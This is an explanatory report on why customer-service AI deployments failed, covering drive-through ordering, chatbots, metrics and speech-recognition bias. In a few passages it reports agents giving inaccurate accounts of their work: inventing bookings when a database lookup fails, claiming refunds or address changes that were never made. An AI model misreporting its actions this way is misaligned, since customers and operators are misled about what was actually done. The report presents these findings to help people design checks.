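# Lessons from failed deployments of conversational AI in customer service

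## What these systems do and what counts as failure

Conversational AI in customer service is software that deals with customers in ordinary speech or writing, by phone, in a chat window or through a drive-through speaker. Since about 2021, restaurants, banks, airlines and online firms have given it work that order-takers and call-centre staff used to do. Some systems only answer questions, while others, known in the industry as AI agents, can also take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Several companies have since switched their systems off, cut them back or rehired people, and some of those have tried again with newer software.

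Only 6% of restaurants used an AI tool for customer orders, although 26% of restaurant operators used some AI tool, mostly for marketing, according to a National Restaurant Association study reported by Restaurant Dive (2026). The burger chain Checkers & Rally's, however, takes 1.1 million drive-through orders a month with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), and orders that needed a crew member's help fell by half between January and December 2026.

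### Three kinds of deployment

Drive-through and phone ordering is the narrowest job because the menu limits what a customer can sensibly ask for. At a drive-through, an employee with a headset is also usually a few metres away. But the software has to recognize speech over the noise of engines, wind and passengers.

Customers use text chatbots on a website or in an app. These chatbots don't have to recognize speech, but they get questions about almost anything, from baggage rules to forgotten passwords. Their answers are in writing, so a customer can save them and hold the company to them.

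Call-centre agents combine the difficulties of the other two. They work by voice, often with access to the customer's account, and a call can run through many turns. They replace or extend interactive voice response (IVR), the "press 1 for billing" menus. *Beyond IVR* (2026) describes one system that handles more than 6,000 calls a day across several client contact centres. Mistakes can also stay hidden for longer than a wrong drive-through order, which the driver notices within minutes. If an address change never reaches the account, the caller may not find out until a letter goes missing.

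### One request from start to finish

Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant operations at Cornell University, phoned a local pizzeria and asked for a single large pizza with pepperoni on one half and only cheese on the other. The AI phone assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas, even after Susskind repeatedly corrected it. There was no easy way to reach a person, so Susskind went to the restaurant, where employees blamed a bug that the restaurant later fixed (Sataua, 2026, *Who’s taking your fast-food order?*).

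On a phone call, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into words, a step that text chatbots skip. Engineers grade the recogniser by word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number the customer spoke. If a caller says "one large, half pepperoni, half plain" and the recogniser writes "have" for the first "half", that is one error in six words, or 17%, but the misheard word specifies how much of the pizza gets pepperoni.

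The system then works out the request, which here is for one item in one size, with two toppings on the same pizza. It consults the relevant source, such as a menu for a pizza order, a written policy for a refund question or an account for a missing parcel. Finally, it answers, acts or passes the conversation to a person, which is called a handover. The people who take over, on site or at a remote desk, are the human fallback. A working handover would have let a person complete the pizzeria order, whatever the bug was.

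### From "I did not understand" to a fluent wrong answer

Older systems follow a script. Designers list the requests they expect, such as "track my order" or "cancel my booking", and attach a fixed reply or form to each. A classifier scores how well the customer's words match each entry. If the threshold is 0.7, a score of 0.85 for "cancel my booking" opens the cancellation form, while a best score of 0.4 triggers a reply such as "Sorry, I did not understand." *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026), which examined 3,030 customer utterances that triggered this kind of reply on one working voice assistant, links the reply to a confidence threshold. The customer gets no help but knows the request failed, and the company can count these failures in its logs.

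*Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) explains that a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce the next word, can recognise a request and write the reply in a single step. Nobody has to foresee each request, so the system can handle wording that a script could not. But unless something stops it, the model writes a reply even when the menu or the account gives it no relevant information, and that reply reads as well as one based on such information.

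In *When the Database Fails*, Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) produced this error on purpose. They took opening requests from two collections of booking dialogues and gave six language models either a valid database result or one of three faults: no match, a result from the wrong domain (trains for a hotel request, say) or a server error. No model invented anything when the result was valid. In the collection that covers five domains, models without special instructions made up venues or booking details in 34% of cases with no match, 40% with a server error and 48% with a wrong-domain result. The paper's headline figure is lower, 30.5% of "failure turns", but the average comes to that only if it includes the fault-free quarter of the test. All six models were small and far weaker than what a company would buy in late 2026, so the results show how the error arises but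 are a poor guide to how often current products make it.

As language models improve, the kinds of mistakes they make change. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that when weaker models were unsure, they tended to repeat themselves, which is easy to spot, while stronger ones shifted towards plausible inventions. AI agents can also claim to have done things they haven't. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), a customer-support benchmark, records a "hallucinated action" when an agent claims to have taken a real-world action without first completing a successful software command. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when none has been issued.

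The contrast between scripted systems and language models has exceptions. A script can match the wrong entry with a high score and give a confident wrong reply, and many companies now put a language model inside a fixed sequence of steps. Still, a company that found failures by counting "I did not understand" replies will miss many of them after switching to a language model. To find them, someone has to check the answers against the menu, the policy or the customer's account.

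### What the usual measures count

Companies most readily quote the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a member of staff getting involved. The resolution rate is the share in which the customer's problem is solved. If 70 of 100 conversations end without staff, containment is 70%. But if 15 of those 70 customers gave up by closing the window, hanging up or, like Susskind, going to the shop, the software's own resolution rate is at most 55%, and lower if some customers left content with a wrong answer. The resolution rate for the whole service could still reach 85% if staff solved all 30 of the other cases.

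Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* lists some of the failures in the gap, including customers stuck in a loop of misunderstanding, requests for help that the bot doesn't recognise, and people who finish the chat and then phone anyway. Calabrio sells analytics software and so has an interest in the problem, but Susskind's call fits the list well enough. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* compares containment with an older metric, average handle time. Call-centre managers were paid bonuses for short calls, which led staff to rush customers and cut off complicated cases. A containment target gives a company a similar reason to make its staff hard to reach.

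A figure labelled "resolution" can also include customers who got no help, because sellers define the word generously. Intercom sells an AI agent named Fin at $0.99 per outcome. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after an answer without asking for more, which it assumes after 24 hours of silence. The company using Fin therefore pays for a frustrated customer who goes away, unless the software detects the frustration and hands over the conversation. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer comes back to the same conversation. If the 15 customers who gave up in the example had all left silently after an answer, the dashboard could show 70 resolutions, and $14.85 of the bill would be for people who got no help.

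Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building such systems, at least splits the resolved total into "resolved confirmed", where the customer agreed that the conversation had worked, and "resolved implied", where the session timed out with nothing pending (Microsoft, *Analyze conversational agents*). Anyone who reads a resolution rate should ask for that split. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* warns that one Microsoft product may divide a single conversation into several sessions while another keeps it whole. A customer who gets the opening hours from the bot and then needs a person for a refund could count as one success out of two in the first product and none out of one in the second.

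Handovers also need sorting by cause before anyone counts them as failures. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds: those a business rule requires, as when a customer wants to transfer more than $25,000; those that follow repeated failures at a task; and those the customer asks for. If a bank's rules require a person to handle every large transfer, a system that hands those customers over is working as designed.

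Restaurants more often quote the intervention rate, the share of conversations begun by the system in which a person has to step in. Some of the best figures come from mystery shops, test visits by paid evaluators who pose as ordinary customers. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice AI. The software took some or all of the order on 92 visits and finished 77 of those orders, an intervention rate of about 16% (15 of 92). Measured against all 120 visits, it completed 64% of orders. Yet PYMNTS, citing *QSR Magazine*'s 2026 drive-through report, says mystery shoppers at the same three chains saw 40% of AI orders completed without an employee. These figures cannot rest on the same count, and a buyer's impression of the technology would depend heavily on which one they saw.

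Order-taking accuracy is the share of orders entered correctly, before the kitchen starts. It is easy to confuse with order accuracy, the share of orders that customers receive exactly as requested, so kitchen mistakes lower it too. In one order-taking error, an Intouch Insight shopper asked for chili as the side of a combo meal, but the system apparently defaulted to fries, so the shopper paid for an extra side. If the system had entered chili and an employee had packed fries, the mistake would have lowered only order accuracy.

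For repeated tasks, researchers use pass^k, the chance that a system completes the same task correctly in all k attempts. A system with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has only about a 66% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

### Four outcomes that pass for one

News coverage tends to file four different events under "AI failure".

One form of failure is withdrawal. CIO Dive reported that McDonald's ended its drive-through test with IBM in 2024, after running it since 2021. A withdrawal may reflect problems with a particular supplier or version rather than with the idea itself. McDonald's still plans to bring a new ordering system to its US restaurants from 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

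Scaling back means a company keeps the system but narrows its use or slows its spread. Taco Bell reconsidered its rollout in 2025 after inconsistent performance, according to Restaurant Dive. But by July 2026 it had voice AI in more than 890 restaurants (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*).

Rehiring after staff cuts is as much a failure of planning as of software. In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot. A system can perform as well as it did in tests and still leave a company short of staff if managers overestimated how many calls it would handle. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027, but nobody has yet counted how many have.

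The last is the single embarrassing incident, such as the wrong advice about bereavement fares that a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for in 2024. One incident can expose a serious weakness and may be enough to make a company liable, but it doesn't show how often the system fails. If a chain that takes 1.1 million orders a month got only one in a thousand wrong, it would still get 1,100 wrong each month, and a customer could post a video of any of them.

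### Why the public record is skewed

Companies have no general duty to report a failed chatbot, so most of what outsiders know comes from the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six steps. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and find it within scope. Losses compound across the steps. With invented rates, a case with a 90% chance at each step reaches the database about 53% of the time, and a case with a 50% chance at each step does so less than 2% of the time. The paper's example of a case that gets through easily is a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral.

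The databases reflect what the media choose to report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the media report what is surprising or controversial, and that only a very small fraction of those reports reach the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such collections overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. "We only talk about technology when it doesn't work," Susskind told Sataua. Susskind's pizza order is on record because a journalist happened to interview the customer, a professor.

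Spectacular failures are better documented than dull ones. A company that lets a pilot lapse has little reason to announce it, and a small firm that shuts off its phone bot makes no news. Nobody knows how many of these quiet withdrawals there have been. Even after McDonald's widely covered withdrawal, CIO Dive noted that the company had not said whether the test succeeded or what measure it had used to judge it.

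Success figures have the opposite bias, since they mostly come from companies that sell the systems or have invested in them. The chicken chain Bojangles and its supplier, Hi Auto, announced in October 2026 that their ordering system handled more than a million orders a week at nearly 500 restaurants with a 98% success rate. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) repeats the figure from a news release without defining success. It might mean orders that no employee touched, orders entered correctly, or orders that did not end in a complaint. Under any of these definitions, the remaining 2% is about 20,000 orders a week.

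Few figures come from outside the trade, so the Intouch Insight visits matter despite their small number. Intouch sells mystery shopping, including visits to voice-AI lanes, so it doesn't gain from a high score for the software, but it does gain if chains feel unsure about their systems.

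## Choosing which requests the system should take

Susskind's half-and-half pizza was an ordinary order, but the phone assistant couldn't enter it. A company can find many such requests before launch by reading what its customers already ask for. It can then sort them by how often they occur, how much their wording and details vary, and whether the system has the data to complete them.

### How to sort the requests

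A good starting point is a sample of several hundred recent conversations from busy and quiet hours. Each conversation is best labeled by the hardest thing the customer wanted, because one hard request is enough to stop an otherwise easy order. Staff can then point out requests the sample missed. A request that turns up once in 1,000 conversations has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500.

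The sample should come from the channel that the system will serve. Yum China, which runs KFC and Pizza Hut in China, gets more than 90% of its orders online. *The C-Smart Agent* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2026) reports that this created a new bottleneck, because restaurant staff used to settle problems face to face. When an app takes the easy orders, the remaining conversations tend to be about problems, so order counts would be a poor guide to what a chatbot there has to handle.

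A team can judge how much a request varies by reading about 50 examples of it and trying to fit them into a fixed form. An order for "a large cola" needs only an item and a size. If 45 of the 50 fit, the variation is low. Language models have made unusual wording less of a problem, but unusual details are as hard to handle as before. An item with ten optional changes, each on or off, has 1,024 versions, and the ordering software must be able to record all of them.

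To check whether the system has the data and access a request needs, the team should list every fact the system must look up and every record it must change. A chatbot that can see a delivery address but can't edit it can't complete a change of address, however well it understands the customer. The team should then start with the most frequent requests, leaving out any with missing data, even if one makes up a third of the traffic.

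Here is the procedure for a drive-through restaurant, with invented counts per 1,000 orders.

| Hardest request in the order | Orders | Variation | Data needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items as listed on the menu | 560 | Low | Menu, prices, current stock | Take |
| Common changes, such as no onions | 250 | Medium | Allowed changes and their prices | Take, then read back |
| Question or correction in mid-order | 90 | High | Ingredients, an order the system can edit | Take if the data has the answer |
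| Collecting an order placed in the app | 50 | Low | Access to app orders | Hand over until the system has access |
| Unlisted substitution | 30 | High | Often only the cook knows | Hand over |
| Complaint about an earlier order | 20 | High | Receipt, refund rules, what was in the bag | Hand over |

Asking to collect an app order is about the simplest request a customer can make, but it goes to an employee because the system has no access to the order. The restaurant should fix this by connecting two databases, since a better language model still wouldn't have access to the order.

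The online shop's counts, also invented, are per 1,000 chats.

| Request | Chats | Variation | Data needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 400 | Low | Carrier's tracking record | Take |
| Return within the rules | 200 | Low | Purchase date, item, return rules | Take |
| Question about a product | 150 | High | Full specifications | Take if the data has the answer |
| New delivery address | 100 | Low | Permission to edit the order before dispatch | Take if the edit goes through |
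| Parcel marked delivered but missing | 90 | Medium | Evidence beyond the tracking record | Hand over |
| Exception to the rules | 60 | High | A manager's judgement | Hand over |

A customer whose parcel is missing and one whose parcel is still on its way may both start by asking, "Where's my order?" If the chatbot checks the tracking record and tells the first customer that the parcel has arrived, it gives a fluent answer that the customer knows is wrong. The shop therefore has to sort these chats by what the record shows as well as by what the customer writes. When a parcel is marked as delivered, the chatbot should ask whether the customer has it, and hand the chat to a person if the answer is no.

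### Why rare requests cause so many failures

Suppose the restaurant lets the software attempt every order, and it fails on 3% of the 810 easier orders in the top two rows and 30% of the 190 harder ones in the other four. It would then fail on about 24 easier orders and 57 harder ones, so 19% of orders would produce 70% of the failures. Halving the error rate on the easier orders would prevent about 12 failures. Handing all the harder orders to staff would prevent up to 57, but would interrupt their work 190 times.

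Rare difficulties also add up. If five difficulties each independently affect 5% of orders, about 23% of orders will have at least one. Difficulties often appear halfway through an order that began normally, so the system has to keep checking whether it can still handle the order.

Substitutions are hard because a change makes sense only in relation to an item the customer has already ordered. One Taco Bell customer, whose Reddit post appears in The Daily Dot's *1,000 waters*, asked for onions on a chalupa and ended up with three chalupas on the order. The customer also tried unsuccessfully to replace meat with black beans.

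Handling sold-out items depends on current menu data. The software can transcribe an order correctly and still sell a milkshake from a machine that broke an hour ago, unless someone updates its menu. To answer a question in mid-order, such as "Is that one spicy?", the system needs an ingredient list, and it then has to resume the order where it left off. When several people speak, a recogniser that doesn't separate voices may attribute a passenger's "no, make it chicken" to the driver and change the driver's meal.

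Customers also make joke requests. In a video that The Daily Dot described, a customer asked Taco Bell's system, in cruder words, for something that wouldn't upset the stomach. The system called in a team member, which was sensible but took up an employee's time before the customer had ordered anything.

Ordinary traffic contains too few of these cases for a useful test, so a company has to write its own. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, drew its test conversations from 34 types of scenario, including large groups, cancellations and complicated dietary needs.

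### The order for 18,000 cups of water

Two videos of Taco Bell's voice AI became international news in August 2025, when the chain had the system at more than 500 restaurants. Dane Mathews, the chain's chief digital and technology officer, had just told *The Wall Street Journal* that the technology "sometimes" let him down and that the company would think carefully about where to use it.

In one video of Taco Bell's AI drive-through, a customer orders 18,000 cups of water. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* says this "seemingly crashed the system". But IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* describes a clip titled "How to Bypass AI", in which the customer calmly makes the request and reaches an employee almost at once. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* also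 says the order was unsuccessful and an employee took over. The bypass account is more convincing because it fits another clip, from The Daily Dot, in which a customer says "One thousand waters" and the system promptly offers to get a team member.

Taco Bell may already have had a limit on quantities, or the number ordered may have triggered a general rule for requests the system couldn't process. McDonald's earlier test with IBM more clearly lacked a limit. The BBC reported that the software mistakenly added hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to one customer's order.

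A quantity limit is a few lines of ordinary code that check an order before it reaches the kitchen, and it works best with two thresholds. If 999 out of 1,000 past orders contained six waters or fewer, the system could ask for confirmation above six and hand the order to an employee above 30. Asking for confirmation still lets someone order for a football team. It also catches mishearing, since a customer who wanted two waters will say no when the system asks about 12. The limit has to count items as well as money, because if water is free, 18,000 cups add nothing to the bill.

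Quantity limits catch only implausible orders. McDonald's customers received unwanted items that included nine sweet teas, according to Fortune (2023). A limit of ten would have allowed the teas, and only reading the order back would have caught the mistake. Refunds and other actions that cost the company money need separate limits.

A customer who orders 1,000 waters to get past the software, as in the bypass videos, is asking for a person. The company should count the order that way when it sorts requests, or its records will overstate the demand for water.

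### The drink that the system kept asking for

In the other video, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the system keeps answering, "and what will you drink with that?" The BBC reported that the video had more than 21.5 million views on Instagram. Nine months earlier, The Daily Dot's *‘100% valid crash out’* (2024) had described the exchange from a TikTok clip. The driver shouts the order, the system pauses and asks, "And your drink?", and the driver leaves.

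The clip starts partway through the conversation, so it doesn't show what went wrong. The recogniser may have missed the words, or the system may have added the Mountain Dew as a separate item and left the meal's drink field empty. In the second case, it would keep asking for a drink that was already on the order.

The safeguard is a record of the order that the software keeps separate from the conversation and updates after everything the customer says. When a customer orders a taco meal, the software records the main item and an empty drink field, then asks about a drink because that field is empty. "Large Mountain Dew" fills the field, so the software does not need to ask again. If the drink is recorded elsewhere in the order, the software can check for a meal without a drink and a drink without a meal, and ask whether they belong together.

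The system should also hand over to a person if it has asked for the same detail twice and still has no answer. This would have ended the Mountain Dew loop, whatever the cause. The system only has to count its questions, not understand the conversation.

A language model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, but it can lose an item if it reconstructs the whole order after each remark. The coffee brand's agent in *Catching One in Five* avoids this by keeping a cart, as a website would, and places an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it.

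The system needs to confirm requests with the customer because a properly filled-in record can still be wrong. *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders* (Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that ran in a web browser and turned typed pizza orders into kitchen tickets. In the paper's opening example, the ticket looks fine but the customer's coke is missing. The model got 88.2% of 1,357 test orders exactly right and made mistakes in about 160. A commercial system would use a much stronger model and should do better, but checking that a ticket is properly filled in still wouldn't reveal that the customer also wanted a coke. The customer can catch the mistake if the system reads the order back or shows it on a screen.

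A system that takes orders must let customers remove items. Fortune described two people at a McDonald's who wanted a cup of ice cream and a bottle of water and grew more and more bewildered as the system kept adding items.

### Refuse, ask again or hand over

The system should refuse requests that nobody at the company could meet, such as a burger at a pizzeria. The browser demo by Ahmed and colleagues answers anything off the menu with a question mark, but a paying customer should at least be told what is available. If the menu file is incomplete, the system will also refuse orders that the kitchen could fill. When an item is only missing from the data, a person should decide whether to accept the order.

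Asking again is useful when the customer left out a detail or the software misheard it. A second attempt will probably work if wind drowned out the word "large", for example. Repeating the question won't help if the software can't record a half-and-half pizza, as Susskind found. One repeat is usually enough, and it should be a narrower question, such as "Is that one pizza or two?"

Handing a request to an employee works if a person could finish it and someone is free. Mathews said people are sometimes better placed to take orders, especially when a restaurant is busy. Busy periods are also when employees have the least time to take over failed conversations, so a restaurant may do better to have a person take orders from the start at lunchtime and use the software in quiet hours. Restaurant Business drew a similar lesson from Taco Bell's experience and argued against treating AI as all or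 nothing.

### The case for automating none of it

The US chicken chain Chick-fil-A has decided not to use AI order-takers at all. In October 2026, its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC that the company wants hospitality "to be human to human" (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Chick-fil-A Says AI Won't Be Taking Your Drive-Thru Order*). His objection was about the warmth of the encounter, so more accurate software wouldn't address it.

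Chick-fil-A still automates much of its work behind the scenes, an approach it calls "human plus". At its restaurant in McDonough, Georgia, a kitchen sits above four drive-through lanes, and a conveyor can deliver a finished order every six seconds. The site can serve two to three times as many cars as a conventional one, even though customers who don't order digitally still give their order to an employee. Staff often walk along the queue with tablets, and Susskind told Sataua that this contact makes the wait more tolerable. A chain whose customers don't meet an employee until the payment window would lose less by automating its order-taking.

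Scoop Upworthy's *Man shares simple 3-word hack to skip Taco Bell’s AI* reports a YouGov survey in which 55% of Americans preferred to order from a person at a drive-through and 4% from an AI chatbot. Another 20% preferred to order online and collect the food, so some of the people who don't want a chatbot don't want to talk to an employee either. Stated preferences are weak evidence of where people will buy food, but 4% should worry a company that promotes itself on service.

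### The case for automating most of it

Checkers & Rally's has shown that software can take routine orders on a large scale. Taco Bell, after its embarrassing summer of 2025, had the technology in 38 states by July 2026, according to Revell. The company now argues mainly that the technology helps its staff. *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that employees at these restaurants no longer have to take every order over a headset and that they quit less. An executive at Yum! Brands, Taco Bell's owner, makes the same case in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* (Rogelberg, 2026).

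The claim is plausible, since taking orders over road noise while doing another job is tiring. But it comes from the company, and restaurants with the system may differ from those without it in pay or management. Not all employees welcome the system, either. Scoop Upworthy quotes a Taco Bell worker on Reddit who called helping customers the best part of the job and begged them to complain about the AI.

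The benefit to staff also depends on automating enough orders. In the restaurant example, the system is designed to hand 100 of every 1,000 orders to employees. If it also passes on half of the 90 questions and corrections, the total is 145. With 60 cars an hour, an employee would have to interrupt other work about nine times an hour and would probably keep the headset on. Connecting the app orders would reduce that to about six times an hour.

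## Testing speech recognition with real accents, noise and mixed languages

A restaurant that gives its software only simple orders will still get some of them wrong if the software mishears the customer. In most voice systems, each step passes its result to the next, so an early mistake often survives to the end. If a customer gets the wrong burger, the company can't tell whether the microphone, the recogniser or the menu data was at fault unless it keeps the output of every step.

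### From the microphone to the read-back

Speech recognition starts with a microphone and software that removes noise. At a drive-through, the microphone also picks up the engine, the wind and sometimes the next car, and a filter that removes too much sound removes quiet consonants too. A traditional phone line loses consonants even in a silent room because it samples sound 8,000 times a second, which preserves frequencies only up to 4,000 hertz. Much of the energy in an "s" is above that limit, so "cheeseburgers" can sound almost like "cheeseburger". Customers notice trouble at this step when the system doesn't respond or asks them to repeat themselves.

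Next, the system has to decide when the customer has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. *People Making Conversation* (2026), a study of how naturally speech models converse, gives 500 milliseconds as the default for OpenAI's GPT Realtime and also tests 300. Many people pause longer than that while reading a menu, so the system may answer "a large..." before the customer says "lemonade". Waiting longer interrupts fewer people but slows everyone down. Going from half a second to a full second adds five seconds to an order with ten turns. OpenAI also offers a detector that judges from the meaning of the words whether the customer has finished.

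*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulated callers who made sounds not meant for the system, such as coughing, murmuring "mm-hmm" or telling someone nearby to hold on. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 correctly ignored such sounds only 6% of the time, while a model from xAI interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. Yet the same OpenAI model scores 95.7% for turn-taking in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses a different test. A good turn-taking score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will handle these sounds well.

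The recogniser then turns the sound into words, and it can get a word wrong, miss one or add one that nobody spoke. An added word is the hardest error for customers to catch, because the system gives no sign of trouble and they may first see the extra item on the bill.

After transcribing the speech, the software matches the words to a menu item or an account action. Picovoice, which sells speech software, warns that a system may hear "Meatatarian Burger" as "Mediterranean Burger" and fail to find it on the menu. A failed match at least prompts a question, but if the menu also had a Mediterranean wrap, the customer might get that instead. Many recognisers accept a list of product names to listen for, but someone has to update the list whenever the menu changes.

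Names and email addresses cause the same trouble on account calls. Ray and colleagues found that failed identity checks were the biggest obstacle in the calls they examined. The systems got names and addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and couldn't do anything else until the caller was verified. A company can avoid much of this by letting callers type an account number on the phone's keypad.

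Finally, the system reads the order back. It should read from the order record, because otherwise it may confirm something that never happened, as one agent in the τ-Voice calls did with a change of shipping address. Noise matters here too, since a driver who can't hear the speaker over the engine may just say yes.

### Models that process speech directly

Newer models take in audio and produce audio without a transcript in between. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) explains that a chained system discards tone of voice when it transcribes speech, before it makes any decision. An angry "fine" and a contented one look the same in writing. The newer models receive the tone but may not use it. They also give the company fewer places to look for a mistake. Even if the supplier provides a transcript, it may not match what the model acted on.

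Neither chains nor direct models are clearly better. In Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena*, a chain from ElevenLabs completed 90.5% of tasks, and GPT-Realtime-2.1, a direct model, completed 91.5%. A chain from Deepgram completed only 73.7%, but direct models ranged from 57.1% to 94.7%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists GPT-4o Mini, a small language model from 2024, as the middle part of the Deepgram chain, which may explain the low score better than the design does. A company with a chain can replace the language model and keep the rest.

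Some products combine the two designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live holds the conversation itself and passes other work to a second model. In its guide *voice agent evaluation*, OpenAI advises testing separately whether GPT-Live gave the second model the right task, whether the second model completed it, and whether GPT-Live then told the customer the true result.

Direct models have improved so fast that test results from early 2026 are already out of date. Ray and colleagues gave three of them 278 simulated customer-service tasks with noise, accents and interruptions, and the models completed between 26% and 38%. A text model completed 85% of the same tasks. In *𝜏-voice*, Sierra, which sells AI agents and employs most of the paper's authors, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

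Artificial Analysis also runs the test, and it gave the model behind Sierra's 67% a score of only 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. A buyer should therefore compare models only within one organisation's results. The best score in Artificial Analysis's results had reached 82.8% by December 2026.

### What word error rate counts

For a chain's recogniser, the formula is

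word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the words substituted, dropped and inserted, and N is the number spoken.

The order "two cheeseburgers no pickles" has four words, so a recogniser that drops or changes one word has a word error rate of 25%. Writing "cheeseburger" for "cheeseburgers" still produces the right meal, but dropping "no" gives the customer the pickles they asked to leave out.

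Word error rate is a poor guide to how many orders contain a mistake. At a 5% rate, a 20-word order would have a 64% chance of at least one wrong word if errors were independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, and many are harmless. A restaurant should compare the order on the ticket with the order the customer gave, and separately count errors in words that change the meal, such as quantities, sizes, item names, "no" and "extra". Word error rate is still useful for finding out why tickets are wrong. If it is low, the fault is probably in how the system matches words to menu items.

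Suppliers' published error rates are hard to compare. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) collected rates from 3.8% to 45% and attributed the spread mostly to differences in the recordings and in the rules for tidying transcripts before scoring. For example, "2" may or may not count as an error for "two".

The choice of test recordings can make a poor recogniser look excellent. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model that had an error rate of 1.79% on audiobook recordings and 32.15% on sentences that a wide range of Americans had recorded on mobile devices. Some suppliers may also tune their models to the public tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes models that reproduced known mistakes in the reference transcripts and filled in words missing from the audio.

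### Who gets misheard

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that recognisers work less well for some people. The study tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 2,141 interview snippets from 73 Black speakers and the same number from 42 white speakers, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The error rate was above 50%, high enough that a transcript may be useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

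The study suggests that a short menu wouldn't remove the gap for a restaurant, even though customers would all order the same things. When Black and white speakers said identical short phrases, the recognisers still made about twice as many errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate of the five, had an error rate of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. The gap therefore came mainly from pronunciation and rhythm, which a menu doesn't change.

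The Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so region may account for some of the difference. Results also varied among the Black speakers, which would be hidden if a test recorded only race. In Rochester, where the Black speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, their median error rate was 20%, close to that of the white Californians.

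*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial systems in 2022, using only speakers from Washington State to avoid regional differences between the groups. Average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for Black and white speakers.

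These averages are rough because each group had four speakers, all reading from word lists. The paper is more useful for showing how the errors arise. For example, some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", and the recogniser writes the wrong word. On an account call, the same pronunciation could cause it to record Jenny as Ginny.

Recognisers have since become much more accurate, but not equally so for everyone. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine that anyone can download. When all the speakers read the same prompts aloud, the best recogniser had an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. The rate for Black speakers was about three times the rate for white speakers, compared with less than twice in the 2020 study. The two studies don't measure progress directly, because read speech is easier to transcribe than conversation. A company that looked only at the ratio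 between groups might choose a worse recogniser, because the smallest ratio belonged to the old model that had a 41.6% error rate for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap.

A larger model can also be worse for one group. Among the versions of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser tested in one study, the largest had nearly equal error rates for Black and white speakers. But its error rate on Indian-accented English was 19%, slightly higher than the smallest version's, and about half of those errors were inserted words. It also turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". A company that upgrades its recogniser should therefore repeat the whole test, including for groups that had no trouble before.

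Direct models have the same weakness. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two models from the first half of 2026 on spoken questions. GPT-Realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1% for those with a Mandarin accent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered 94.6% and 89.8%. With both models, speakers with a Mandarin accent got almost twice as many wrong answers. Results for Indian and Spanish accents fell in between.

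Products also differ widely in how well they handle accents. When Ray and colleagues added accents to otherwise clean retail calls, the share of tasks completed fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's model, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. The callers were synthetic voices and all the models are now old, so the figures are at best a rough guide. But a buyer can't assume that one product copes with accents because another does.

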